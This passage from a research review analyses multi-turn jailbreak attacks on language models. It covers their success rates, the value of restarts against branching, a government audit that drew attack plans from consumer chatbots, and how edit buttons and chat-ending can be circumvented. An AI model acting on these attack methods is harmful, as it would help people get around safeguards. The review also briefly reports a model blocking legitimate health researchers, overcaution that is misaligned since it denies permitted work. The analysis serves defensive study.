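Other studies have checked model judges against independent standards, with fair but imperfect results. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's own classifier on 84.5% of replies and with Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on 69.1%. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 132 replies with those of three people. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that model scorers did not always follow its definition of success in automated Crescendo runs. Five of the attacks were repeated by hand to confirm that they worked.

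Published success rates for the same attack vary widely, partly because studies use different judges and budgets. Rahman and colleagues list a 17.5% success rate for Chain of Attack against GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues measured 92.5% with the large budget and the attack's own judge, and 49.1% with all three judges. X-Teaming reached 94.3% against GPT-4o in its original paper, but 48% when Guo and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own attack.

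### Which components matter

To find out why some attacks work better than others, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced one component at a time. The target was GPT-4o, with up to 20 requests and three retries per turn. Replacing the generator with one from another attack made the largest difference, reducing success substantially. Crescendo and X-Teaming use the target's last reply to generate each message, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain Crescendo's advantage.

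Changing the refiner or the flow controller had a moderate effect. The flow-control result doesn't measure how useful it is to go back to an earlier turn, because Zhang and colleagues simplified Chain of Attack's controller to retry the current turn instead of going back. They did this to make the components interchangeable. The controllers then differed mainly in when they retried. Some did so after a refusal, and others when a reply scored too low or moved away from the goal.

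Zhang and colleagues also tested restarts by running complete attacks up to 15 times, skipping behaviours on which they had already succeeded. One version used X-Teaming's generator with a new plan for each run. The other used Crescendo's generator with the same general plan every time, relying on random variation in its wording. Crescendo's version reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's improved more slowly but ended at about the same level.

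So a new conversation can help an attacker even without a new idea. In an earlier test, Rahman and colleagues gave X-Teaming more plans to use against a Llama 3 model with extra training against multi-turn attacks. Success rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, and ten more plans added nothing. They credit the variety of the plans, but 40 plans also mean four times as many new conversations, which could account for much of the gain.

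Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the strongest components of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack, CrescendoX, and tested it on 21 models. They allowed up to 20 requests and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and used only the five-point judge. CrescendoX did better than both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of the models. Its success rate ranged from 18.2% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model from Mistral. Against GPT-5 it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming.

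The two exceptions were Anthropic models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo alone succeeded on 30.8% of behaviours and the combined attack on 24.5%. On Haiku 4.5, the figures were 21.4% and 18.2%. These rates are for each service as a whole, which may include filters around the model, so they can't be read as measurements of safety training alone.

X-Teaming had an attack success rate of 3.1% on Sonnet 4.5. Its original paper reports 96.2% on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 50 plans with up to ten turns each. Sonnet 4.5 may be far more resistant, but X-Teaming had only one plan and 20 requests in the later test, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the difference is due to the model.

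The 21-model test does show that an attacker can often succeed against many models with a few retries at the latest turn, without branching or even restarting.

### Searching a tree of conversations

Some attacks use branches much more systematically than Chain of Attack does. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) describes an attack that treats a conversation as a tree. At each turn, the attacker writes several possible next messages for every open branch and sends them all. It scores the replies by how far the target complied and keeps only the best branches. It also uses what it learns on one branch in the others. An AI system called Zochi designed the attack and ran the experiments.

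The attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 41% of 100 behaviours with one branch and on 97% with five. Zhou and Arel did not hold the number of requests equal, so some of this gain must come from trying more often. If every behaviour had the same 41% chance, five separate conversations would produce at least one success on roughly 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93%, of them. By this estimate, branching added only about four percentage points over five ordinary attempts.

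However, that calculation overstates how well restarts work, because some behaviours are much harder than others. When Zhou and Arel also ran Crescendo against GPT-4, it succeeded on 31.7% of behaviours in one attempt and 70.9% in ten. If every behaviour had had the same 31.7% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98%. Five restarts of Tempest's single line would therefore probably have fallen well short of 93%.

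A comparison at similar cost also favours the tree:

| Attack on GPT-4 | Attempts | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 1 | 6 | 31.7% |
| GOAT | 1 | 6 | 46.6% |
| Crescendo | 10 | 60 | 70.9% |
| GOAT | 10 | 60 | 87.9% |
| Tempest | 1 | 48.2 on average | 97.0% |

GOAT is another automated attack whose attacker model chooses from several known techniques as the conversation develops. A single GOAT attempt did slightly better than Tempest with one branch. This suggests that Tempest outperforms ten GOAT attempts because of its search, not because its messages are better.

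These results still call for caution. The average of 48.2 requests covers only successful attacks, while the 60 requests for Crescendo and GOAT cover all ten attempts, successful or not. Tempest's branches also share information, while the separate attempts did not. An attacker who restarts could carry information between attempts too, so Tempest's 9-point lead over GOAT may partly reflect this sharing. The results are also for GPT-4, which is now an old model.

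DialTree, an attack by Guo and colleagues, builds a tree of conversations only while the attacker model is being trained. The attacker practises on a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, and tries four different messages at each point in a conversation of up to five turns. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for the lines of conversation that succeeded, which makes it more likely to repeat them.

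In the tests, the trained attacker had one conversation of up to five turns for each behaviour, with no branches. Guo and colleagues left out the tree search because it would have taken too many requests, and a provider might limit or block a client that sent them. The attacker still succeeded on an average of 81.5% of behaviours across 12 models, and on 71% for Claude 4 Sonnet. X-Teaming averaged about 37% in the same comparison.

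Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker on separate conversations instead of a tree, and its success was 9.8 points lower on average across three target models. When they kept the tree but removed the rules for discarding useless branches, success fell by about 25 points. The tree therefore helped the attacker learn, though less than the rules did.

In DialTree, the attacker learns by branching on a privately run model, where no provider can detect or prevent it. The provider's service then receives only a short linear conversation, so removing the edit button or recording abandoned branches would do nothing against this attack.

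### Removing failures and remembering them

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of returning to an earlier point. Its attack removes a failed turn from the conversation, records what went wrong and tries again. The paper compares the full attack with versions that lack the removal step, the record or both.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
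| Removes failed turns and remembers them | 51.1% |
| Removes failed turns, with simpler notes about them | 48.3% |
| Removes failed turns and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Leaves failed turns in the conversation | 35.6% |

Going back raised the success rate by 15.5 points when the attacker remembered the failure, but made almost no difference otherwise. This fits the earlier caution that an attacker who learns from abandoned branches may do better on the next try. The full attack and the version that left failures in place used about the same number of tokens (6,092 and 6,201), so it is less likely that the full attack did better by using more compute, although the two may have made different numbers of requests.

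In one set of runs, the attacker rejected about half of all its turns, but only 15% to 21% of those rejections were followed directly by an accepted turn. If every try had the same chance of being accepted, about half would have been. The gap arises partly because a run that uses up its retries ends on a rejection, and 68% to 94% of the multi-turn runs did so. But it also suggests that a turn that has failed once is often a hard one, and that repeated tries from the same point bring diminishing returns.

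### A test that changes only the level of access

None of these experiments compares linear conversations, restarts and branches while keeping everything else the same. In their survey, Li and colleagues treat attacks that coordinate several branches as a separate class, but they ran controlled experiments only on linear attacks. They found no implementation of branching attacks that would let them test one component at a time.

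A controlled test would use one attacker model, one target and one judge, and give the attacker the same number of requests, say 50 per behaviour, at each of the first three levels of access: a linear conversation, restarts and branches. Requests on branches that the attacker later abandoned would count too. Zhang and colleagues' test bench already has a command for returning to an earlier turn, so the test would not require new software.

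The attacker should keep the same notes at every level, since *Reject, Remember, Retry* shows that memory can matter as much as the ability to go back. The same judge should guide the attack and score the result, so that no version stops early on a weak reply. The attack should need several turns and the target should refuse often, because checkpoints save little otherwise.

The test would also have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 40% and 50%, it would need about 385 behaviours at each level if the groups were independent. Using the same behaviours at every level would reduce that number. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, which is enough for such a test.

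A useful additional group would have the attacker spend all 50 requests on opening messages in new chats. If that group did as well as the others, the earlier turns would not be helping the attacker, and a checkpoint would have no progress to save.

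## Do the earlier turns matter, or only the number of tries?

Returning to a checkpoint helps an attacker only if the model is more likely to give a harmful reply from that point than at the start of a new chat. Suppose the attacker's last message gets a harmful reply with probability s when sent alone, and with probability r when it follows certain earlier turns. If r and s differ, the attack is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the earlier turns as well as the last message. If they are equal, the attacker could have used the earlier requests to send the last message again.

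Many comparisons can't separate the effect of earlier turns from the effect of more tries, because a longer conversation also contains more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to the gradual build-up of the conversation. But if five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to keep the last message the same and change only what comes before it.

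### The same last message after different histories

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, a study of their attack, STAR. The attack gives the target model a role to play and then continues for up to seven turns. Across five targets (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3), it succeeded on 74.0% to 96.1% of 50 HarmBench behaviours. These rates don't isolate the effect of the history, because the attack also retries and rewords its messages. It also replaces the model's refusals in the transcript with harmless text, which requires level 4 access, the ability to edit earlier turns.

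For the test itself, they altered the earlier turns of conversations and left the final question unchanged.

| Change to the history | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns in random order | Substantially lower |
| Each earlier turn cut to 30% or 50% of its length | Lower |
| Only the last one or two earlier turns kept | Lower, and worse with two turns than with one |
| A refusal inserted at the start, middle or end | Lower in every position, especially late in the conversation |
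| A refusal in place of the first turn | Lower, and one of the strongest effects of a refusal |

Shuffling is the most informative change because it keeps the same turns and alters only their order. It shows that order matters, but not that the model's resistance wears down turn by turn. A shuffled conversation may stop making sense, for instance when a follow-up comes before the thing it refers to. Keeping two turns also worked no better than keeping one, as it should have if every turn brought the model closer to complying. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle turns act as noise once the opening is removed.

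They also ran the attack without history, sending each message in a new chat. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this lowered the success rate against the smaller Llama 3 model by 25.5 points, more than removing any other part of the attack. The full attack succeeded on 94.0% of the requests, so separate messages would still have succeeded on roughly 70%. Removing the attack's retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points, nearly as much as removing the history.

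Their internal measurements suggest that the opening message matters more than the build-up. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction in models' internal activations that is associated with refusal. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the final-layer reading along this direction was 2.35 for the original harmful request. During the attack it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. The first turn accounted for 94% of the drop, when there was hardly any history to accumulate, although Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the readings as a steady drift away from refusal. The reading is also a poor predictor of whether an attack succeeds. It stayed clearly positive during X-Teaming attacks, which still succeeded on 85.5% of behaviours against this model, compared with 89.0% for STAR.

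In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) used a simpler design in which the attacker never adapts or retries. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 sets of five user messages that begin harmlessly and end with a harmful request. The request concerns an illegal activity in 1,000 sets and is for offensive content in the other 500. Each target received either all five messages in order or only the last one in a new chat. The judge model agreed with human reviewers on 98% of the replies they checked.

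| Illegal activities | Last message alone | All five messages | Fewest lone tries that could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1 |

The last column gives the smallest N for which 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ reaches the rate for all five messages. These numbers are minimums, because some requests are harder than others.

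For GPT-4o Mini, the number of tries can't explain the result. The conversation took five requests, and sending the last message alone five times would have succeeded on at most 3.5% of the topics. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were also clearly more likely to comply after the earlier turns. But sending them the last message alone two or three times might have worked as well as the full conversation, so it is unclear whether the conversation was the best use of five requests. For the other three models, the earlier turns made little difference.

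With offensive content, the earlier turns raised the attacker's success rate by 5.8 to 9.6 points on three OpenAI models but lowered it by 7.8 points on GPT-4o and 10.6 points on GPT-5 Mini.

Earlier turns can also make newer models less likely to comply. In some of Jordan's August 2026 conversations, the user asked a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution before asking for the negative opinion. This lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Compliance fell from 29.3% to 10.8% on Opus 5 and from 24.7% to 0.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the final question and the number of tries were the same in both conditions, so this is path dependence. For these questions, an attacker would do better starting from an empty chat than returning to a checkpoint after the factual question. The effect could be different for requests for harmful instructions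 or after a longer build-up.

### How much of the history the last message needs

Even where earlier turns help, some of them may be unnecessary. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Turns Matter* by removing one earlier turn at a time and generating a new reply to the same final message. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the removals made the final reply safe, while the other 52.9% left it unsafe. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the removals made the attack succeed.

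The 47.1% probably overstates how many turns an attack needs, because He and colleagues compared the new reply only with the original one, not with other replies to the full history. If a final message succeeded 80% of the time with its full history, it would fail by chance after about a fifth of the removals, and those removals would seem to matter even if they had no effect.

He and colleagues also found that the effect of an early refusal depends on the target model. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, could recover after a refusal in the first two of five turns, but attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker might therefore gain more on gpt-oss-20b from returning to a point before a refusal, although conversations that met an early refusal may have had other problems too.

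In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of the history an attacker still needs once the later messages exist. They took successful attacks of up to five turns and sent only the last message in a new chat, then the last two, and so on, with the target writing new replies each time. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score. In one example, the last message alone scored four out of five and the last two together scored five, so the effective horizon was two.

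Across 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the messages. Judging from the averages, about 54% of X-Teaming attacks that succeeded in two turns needed only the second message, as did about 64% of those by TROJail, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

These figures can't settle whether the history matters, because each length gives the attack another opportunity to succeed by chance. Suppose the history had no effect and every replay had a one-in-five chance of recovering the score. Among five-message attacks with at least one successful replay, the shortest successful replay would average 2.56 messages, which is also 51% of the full length. But a third of the attacks would fail on every replay, so the actual share of such failures would help show whether the history matters. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that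 repeating each replay would make the estimates more reliable.

The replays are still informative about attackers who can restart but not branch. The restart calculation assumed that these attackers lose all their progress when they restart. That may be nearly true while they are still looking for messages that work, but once they have found them, they can often recover their progress by retyping about half of the messages.

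Even if the final version of an attack doesn't need the earlier messages, they can also help the attacker find the later ones. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this by changing how much credit TROJail's training gave to messages outside the effective horizon. Giving these messages no credit lowered success in four of nine tests, while giving them reduced credit raised it in all nine, by an average of 6.9 points.

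### The case for counting tries

Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues expressed the sceptical view in the title of a 2025 paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit the paper with raising the question of whether conversational history is necessary. If it isn't, an attacker should do as well with single messages, given enough tries.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and merged the user's messages from each into one long message, in three different formats, leaving out the model's replies. Their headline result, that single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points, compares the best of three formats with one run of the conversation. When each format got one try, the single message did better in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, with an average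 advantage of 1.8 points.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Ha and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 and counted 0.25 or higher as a success. If only a perfect score counts, the merged message did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, by about five points on average over all twelve. So a conversation may still get more complete answers. The experiment shows that an attacker can often do without the model's replies and the separate turns. It doesn't show that the earlier messages are unnecessary, because the merged message keeps everything the user wrote.

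*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained AI attackers to manipulate another AI agent using either one message or several. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget, but settled on messages of only about 70 tokens.

*PsychJail* (2026) allowed its attacker five turns, and the median success against each of four targets came on the first turn. But the attacker's training rewarded early success, which encouraged it to seek a harmful reply immediately. The result therefore shows that one message is often enough, but not that later turns would be useless when the first message fails.

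Some evidence suggests that attacks succeed on additional requests in later turns. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared automated searches over single messages and over conversations. Which succeeded more often depended on the task and the target, but the later turns of the conversations always revealed additional failures. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave conversations and single messages one attempt each and found that the conversations exposed more failures. However, the single messages came from a different method, so they may just have been weaker attacks.

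The number of tries can be enough to change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that hides it in a fictional scenario. Against Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the rewriting attack was ahead by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the other attack only one, but behind by 50 points when each was allowed up to five. For the second comparison, they also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

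### Going back to the best turn

None of these comparisons involves a checkpoint. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested a checkpoint more directly. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker for five turns on 159 HarmBench behaviours, then allowed failed attacks up to five more turns. The six target models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The attacker either continued from the end of the failed conversation, returned to the highest-scoring turn and kept everything before it, or opened a new chat and replayed only the messages needed to recover that turn's score. The table shows averages over the six targets.

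| Starting point for the extra turns | X-Teaming: gain in success | X-Teaming: requests | ActorBreaker: gain in success | ActorBreaker: requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the failed conversation | 8.8 points | 17.1 | 14.2 points | 6.1 |
| Highest-scoring turn, full history | 10.5 points | 16.6 | 14.2 points | 6.1 |
| Highest-scoring turn, shortest history | 17.4 points | 16.3 | 19.2 points | 8.6 |

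Returning to the best turn with its full history added less than two points for X-Teaming and nothing for ActorBreaker. This comes close to testing linear conversations against branching ones, and it suggests that checkpoints helped these attackers very little.

This result may not generalise far, because the attacker went back only once, and always to the turn with the highest score, which could be a dead end or a lucky reply. An attacker who branches repeatedly and keeps notes might gain more, as the one in *Reject, Remember, Retry* did.

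The shortest history worked best against all six targets. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of behaviours in its first five turns. With extra turns, it reached 22.0% from the end of the failed conversation, 25.1% from the best turn and 33.9% from the shortest history. Wei, Lee and Erichson conclude that unnecessary history can hinder an attack. For ActorBreaker, extra tries may explain part of the improvement, because finding the shortest history took about 40% more requests in total. Extra tries can't explain X-Teaming's improvement, because it needed slightly fewer requests.

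The most successful method doesn't require branching, because the attacker replays its own messages in a new chat. It would still work in an interface that doesn't let users edit or return to earlier turns. The experiment had no group that restarted from an empty chat, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the messages the attacker kept.

### When a saved state repays its cost

A conversation can make a harmful reply more likely and still be a poor use of requests. Suppose the last message succeeds 2% of the time alone and 6% of the time after four earlier messages. Suppose also that the four earlier messages never fail and that all tries are independent. An attacker with 50 requests then has these options:

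| Use of 50 requests | Tries of the last message | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Send only the last message, each time in a new chat | 50 | 64% |
| Repeat the whole five-message conversation | 10 | 46% |
| Repeat only the last two messages, if they work as well | 25 | 79% |
| Hold the conversation once, then keep returning to the end of the fourth turn | 46 | 94% |

In this example, single messages would beat whole conversations in a test with equal budgets, even though the earlier turns triple the chance of success. An attacker who can only restart has to repeat the earlier turns on every try, so they are worth sending only if they make the last message almost five times as likely to succeed. An attacker who can branch sends them only once, so with a large budget even a small increase is enough. Experiments in which multi-turn attacks do no better than repeated single messages therefore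 don't show that checkpoints are useless.

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's results on illegal activities, the earlier messages made GPT-4o Mini about 48 times as likely to comply, so the whole conversation would be worth sending even if the attacker had to restart each time. They made GPT-5 only 1.5 times as likely to comply. If every topic had the same chance of success, an attacker targeting GPT-5 would do better to repeat the last message on its own, unless they could return to the fourth turn, in which case returning there would be better.

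But GPT-5 may always refuse requests on some topics when they stand alone, yet answer them after the earlier turns. Repeating the last message on its own would never succeed on those topics, so even an attacker limited to restarts would need the earlier turns. Kumarappan and Mujoo sent each version only once, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Sending the last message 100 times from each starting point, as Nguyen and colleagues did with single requests, would give separate estimates of r and s for each topic.

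## Persistence, edited messages and ended chats in consumer products

In most of the experiments so far, a program sent the attacker's messages and could drop a refusal from the transcript. People who use a chat model through a website or an app can only keep typing, open a new chat and edit some of their own messages. A US government audit released in November 2026 found that these options were enough to get dangerous help from each of the four most-used products in less than 12 hours.

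### Four covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October 16 and released on November 18, the investigators chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two products to each scenario and ran one test per product. GAO labels the products A to D without revealing which is which.

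At some point, all four products refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators still got what GAO judged to be enough information from each one to plan and carry out an attack. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the products assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's analysis of the audit, describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts based on published work from a US standards agency, a nonprofit research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four products. They then improvised follow-up messages in response to what each product had written. They had planned to give up after 24 working hours without a result, but every test took less than 12.

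The improvised messages succeeded, which fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker does better by building on the target's last reply than by planning every message in advance. But GAO wasn't comparing the two approaches, and the improvised messages came later and may have been more numerous.

The tests are evidence of what a persistent person can get from a consumer product, but they also leave unclear how much the investigators gained from returning to earlier points. Improvised follow-ups require only a linear conversation. GAO attributes its success to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which could include editing a refused message or opening a new chat, but it keeps the prompts secret for safety reasons.

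### How GAO judged the results

Most of the jailbreak experiments described earlier used a model to judge the replies, but GAO used people. According to Brinsa, its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, and checked parts of the plans in person. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO counted information as viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. The plans contained mistakes, including a date on which the suggested venue had no event. This standard is still much more demanding than a judge model's score, although GAO applied it to only four cases.

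One company judged its product's replies very differently. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer that the company had sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts by outcome. He said the model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused another third, and steered towards something less harmful in the rest. The company was probably OpenAI, which told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies. It judged that three of them fell short of its current policy.

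A failure rate below 1% is compatible with GAO's result. If each reply had an independent 3-in-325 chance of breaking the policy, a user who sent 325 messages would get at least one such reply about 95% of the time. A user could also assemble a plan from replies that are each acceptable on their own, which is closer to Brinsa's reading of the case. An attacker who depends on a rare bad reply can save requests by returning to a checkpoint after each refusal, but one who collects acceptable answers may have few refusals to undo.

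In either case, the investigators had a large search budget. The 325 replies are more than six times the 50 requests that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their larger setting. Usage limits cap the search budget in a consumer product. The investigators started on free plans and later raised their limits by buying Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok subscriptions. Paying may also have changed how Grok moderated their chats, because its maker, SpaceXAI, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paid accounts in the US.

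Some enforcement came too late to matter. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. A suspension works mainly by destroying an attacker's progress, so it does little once the attacker has read the last reply. If one product refused about a hundred of its prompts, a limit of three refusals per account would have interrupted that test early, with the drawbacks for ordinary users described earlier.

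All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. According to FedScoop, Anthropic told GAO that it expects attackers to get past any one safeguard and therefore uses several layers. It also objected to the comparison between models. The audit can't support a ranking because it tested each product only once, on one scenario. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

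### Cisco's five-turn tests

Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, needed much shorter conversations. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, summarises a July Wall Street Journal report on their tests. The researchers gradually steered conversations around the models' restrictions and obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Across 15 models, the success rate ranged from 8% to 88%.

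An attacker can steer a model gradually, as GAO did with its follow-ups, in a conversation that can only be added to. But a five-turn limit restricts only the length of each conversation, so the attacker may still use many conversations or retries. An 88% success rate with one conversation per request would be much more alarming than the same rate with ten. The gap between Cisco's five turns and GAO's hundreds of prompts may also reflect their different goals, since a complete plan that satisfies outside experts takes more work than a single harmful reply.

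Stricter refusals would make both kinds of test harder to pass, but they can block legitimate users. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A legitimate user who is blocked will naturally try to rephrase the question, and chat products make this easy.

### Editing and regenerating

Most chat products have a button that regenerates the latest reply. This is a retry with the same transcript, so the user gets a new draw from the same distribution. Editing a message changes the transcript, and products differ in which messages users can edit. Barry and Hines found two patterns in their September 2026 paper.

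| Product | Messages the user can edit | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Duck.ai | Only the latest one | The edited message takes the place of the old one |
| ChatGPT, Claude | Any earlier one | The product opens a new branch at that point and keeps the old one |

In the seaside example, a ChatGPT or Claude user who has reached the fourth turn can still rewrite u3, the question about the dullest town, removing the model's refusal. A Gemini user at that point can rewrite only u4, so the refusal in the third turn stays. ChatGPT and Claude therefore give ordinary users level 3 access, while Gemini gives them access between levels 2 and 3. None of the three lets users rewrite the model's replies, which would be level 4.

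An attacker can work within Gemini's limit by editing a question as soon as it is refused, while it is still the latest message. An attacker who does this after every refusal loses one request each time, the same as an attacker with full branching. Russinovich and colleagues edited refused questions this way when they ran Crescendo by hand in ChatGPT and Gemini.

Gemini's limit on returning to earlier turns matters when one reply means that every later request will fail. If that reply comes in the second turn and the user doesn't notice until the fourth, a Gemini user has to open a new chat, while a ChatGPT or Claude user could go back and keep the first turn.

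### Why honest users want to change the history

In Barry and Hines's study, 16 of the 17 participants, who could choose more than one answer, said they corrected a chat model by adding another message. Twelve copied an old prompt, changed it and sent it again, six edited the original message, and four opened a new chat. Sixteen of the 17 named Gemini among the chatbots they knew best, so the low figure for editing may partly reflect how little Gemini lets users edit.

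A follow-up correction leaves the mistake in the transcript. In one of the study's tasks, the user asks for Ireland's GDP in 2021 and then for its largest categories. The user then says they meant Iceland and, after another reply, that they meant 2022. The model processes all of this for each new reply, including figures for the wrong country and the wrong year. Barry and Hines call this "context pollution".

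Barry and Hines measured the saving in tokens using three pairs of example conversations, one pair for each task. Conversations corrected by follow-up messages averaged eight messages and 581 tokens, with 71% of the tokens in messages that a later correction had replaced. Conversations rewritten with their editable chat program averaged four messages and 238 tokens. The largest saving came from removing a digression, which cut one transcript from 712 tokens to 66. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the saving in everyday use could be quite different.

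The participants found the editable version clearer and easier to use, and they were less inclined to start a new conversation. Fifteen of the 17 said they would be likely to use such a feature. However, Barry and Hines compared it with a chat in which participants corrected mistakes by adding messages, not with the branching that ChatGPT and Claude already offer. It therefore isn't clear how much of the benefit requires rewriting the model's replies and how much users could get by editing an earlier question. The participants were also mostly technology professionals.

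Some users disliked losing the original text when the program rewrote a conversation, and their comments suggested a need for version history or a way to compare the old and new versions. Branching meets part of that need because it keeps the old version. An honest user may therefore want a checkpoint for the same reason an attacker does, which is to try something else without losing what went well.

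The edit button is hard to remove without harming legitimate use, because a user who changes "Ireland" to "Iceland" performs the same operation as one who softens a refused request. Removing it would force an attacker to ask again below the refusal or start over, which could hinder the attack considerably if the model tends to keep refusing. But the attacker could still copy old messages into a new chat, as 12 of the 17 participants already do in some form with their own prompts. In the experiment by Wei, Lee and Erichson, replaying a short part of the old conversation in a new chat worked better than returning to the best turn with its full history.

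### Ending a chat without deleting its past

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. In its announcement, the company described this mainly as part of exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI models, whose moral status it was highly uncertain about, but also mentioned a broader relevance to alignment and safeguards. Claude was to end a chat only when a user asked it to, or in rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. Anthropic instructed it not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

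Under the announced rules, the user could send no more messages in the ended conversation but could start a new one immediately. The user could also edit and retry earlier messages to create new branches of the ended conversation. Anthropic allowed this so that people wouldn't lose important long-running chats.

Ending a chat stops the user from continuing that transcript, but they can still return to any earlier point in it. If Claude ends a conversation after the tenth turn, the user can edit the tenth message and continue from the end of the ninth turn, and nothing in the new transcript shows that the chat ended. Ending the chat therefore hinders an attacker about as much as an ordinary refusal does.

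Being able to branch from an ended chat makes a large difference in the earlier five-turn example with p = 0.2. Under a hypothetical rule that ends a chat at its third refusal, the attack would take 25 requests on average if users could branch from the ended chat. If they couldn't, and each new chat started from nothing, it would take about 801, as it did with a limit on each account. A real attacker would probably need fewer than 801, because they could save the successful messages and paste them into the next chat.

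Ending a chat may still serve the purpose Anthropic gave for it, even though the user can undo it. It stops the abusive exchange, and the user has to choose to go back. Some people will calm down or leave instead. Those who return decide how much of the abuse Claude reads again, because the new transcript contains only what came before the point they branch from, which may include none of the abuse. Claude also has no memory of having ended the chat. A determined user could repeat this many times, so the feature protects the model much better against someone who has lost their temper than against someone who intends to continue.

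The provision also limits the harm when Claude ends a chat by mistake. If Claude misreads a violent scene and ends a novelist's chat, the novelist can rephrase the last message and keep months of work. If Anthropic locked every branch, the novelist would lose access to the whole conversation, while an abusive user could still open a new chat. To make an ending last beyond one chat, Anthropic would need a record of the user that carries over between conversations, and any mistake in that record would carry over too.

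## Conversation histories forged by the client

In ChatGPT and Claude, a user can go back only to points that the conversation has reached. If an attack depends on four favourable replies, the attacker still has to get all four from the model. An attacker who can write the model's earlier messages can invent those replies instead.

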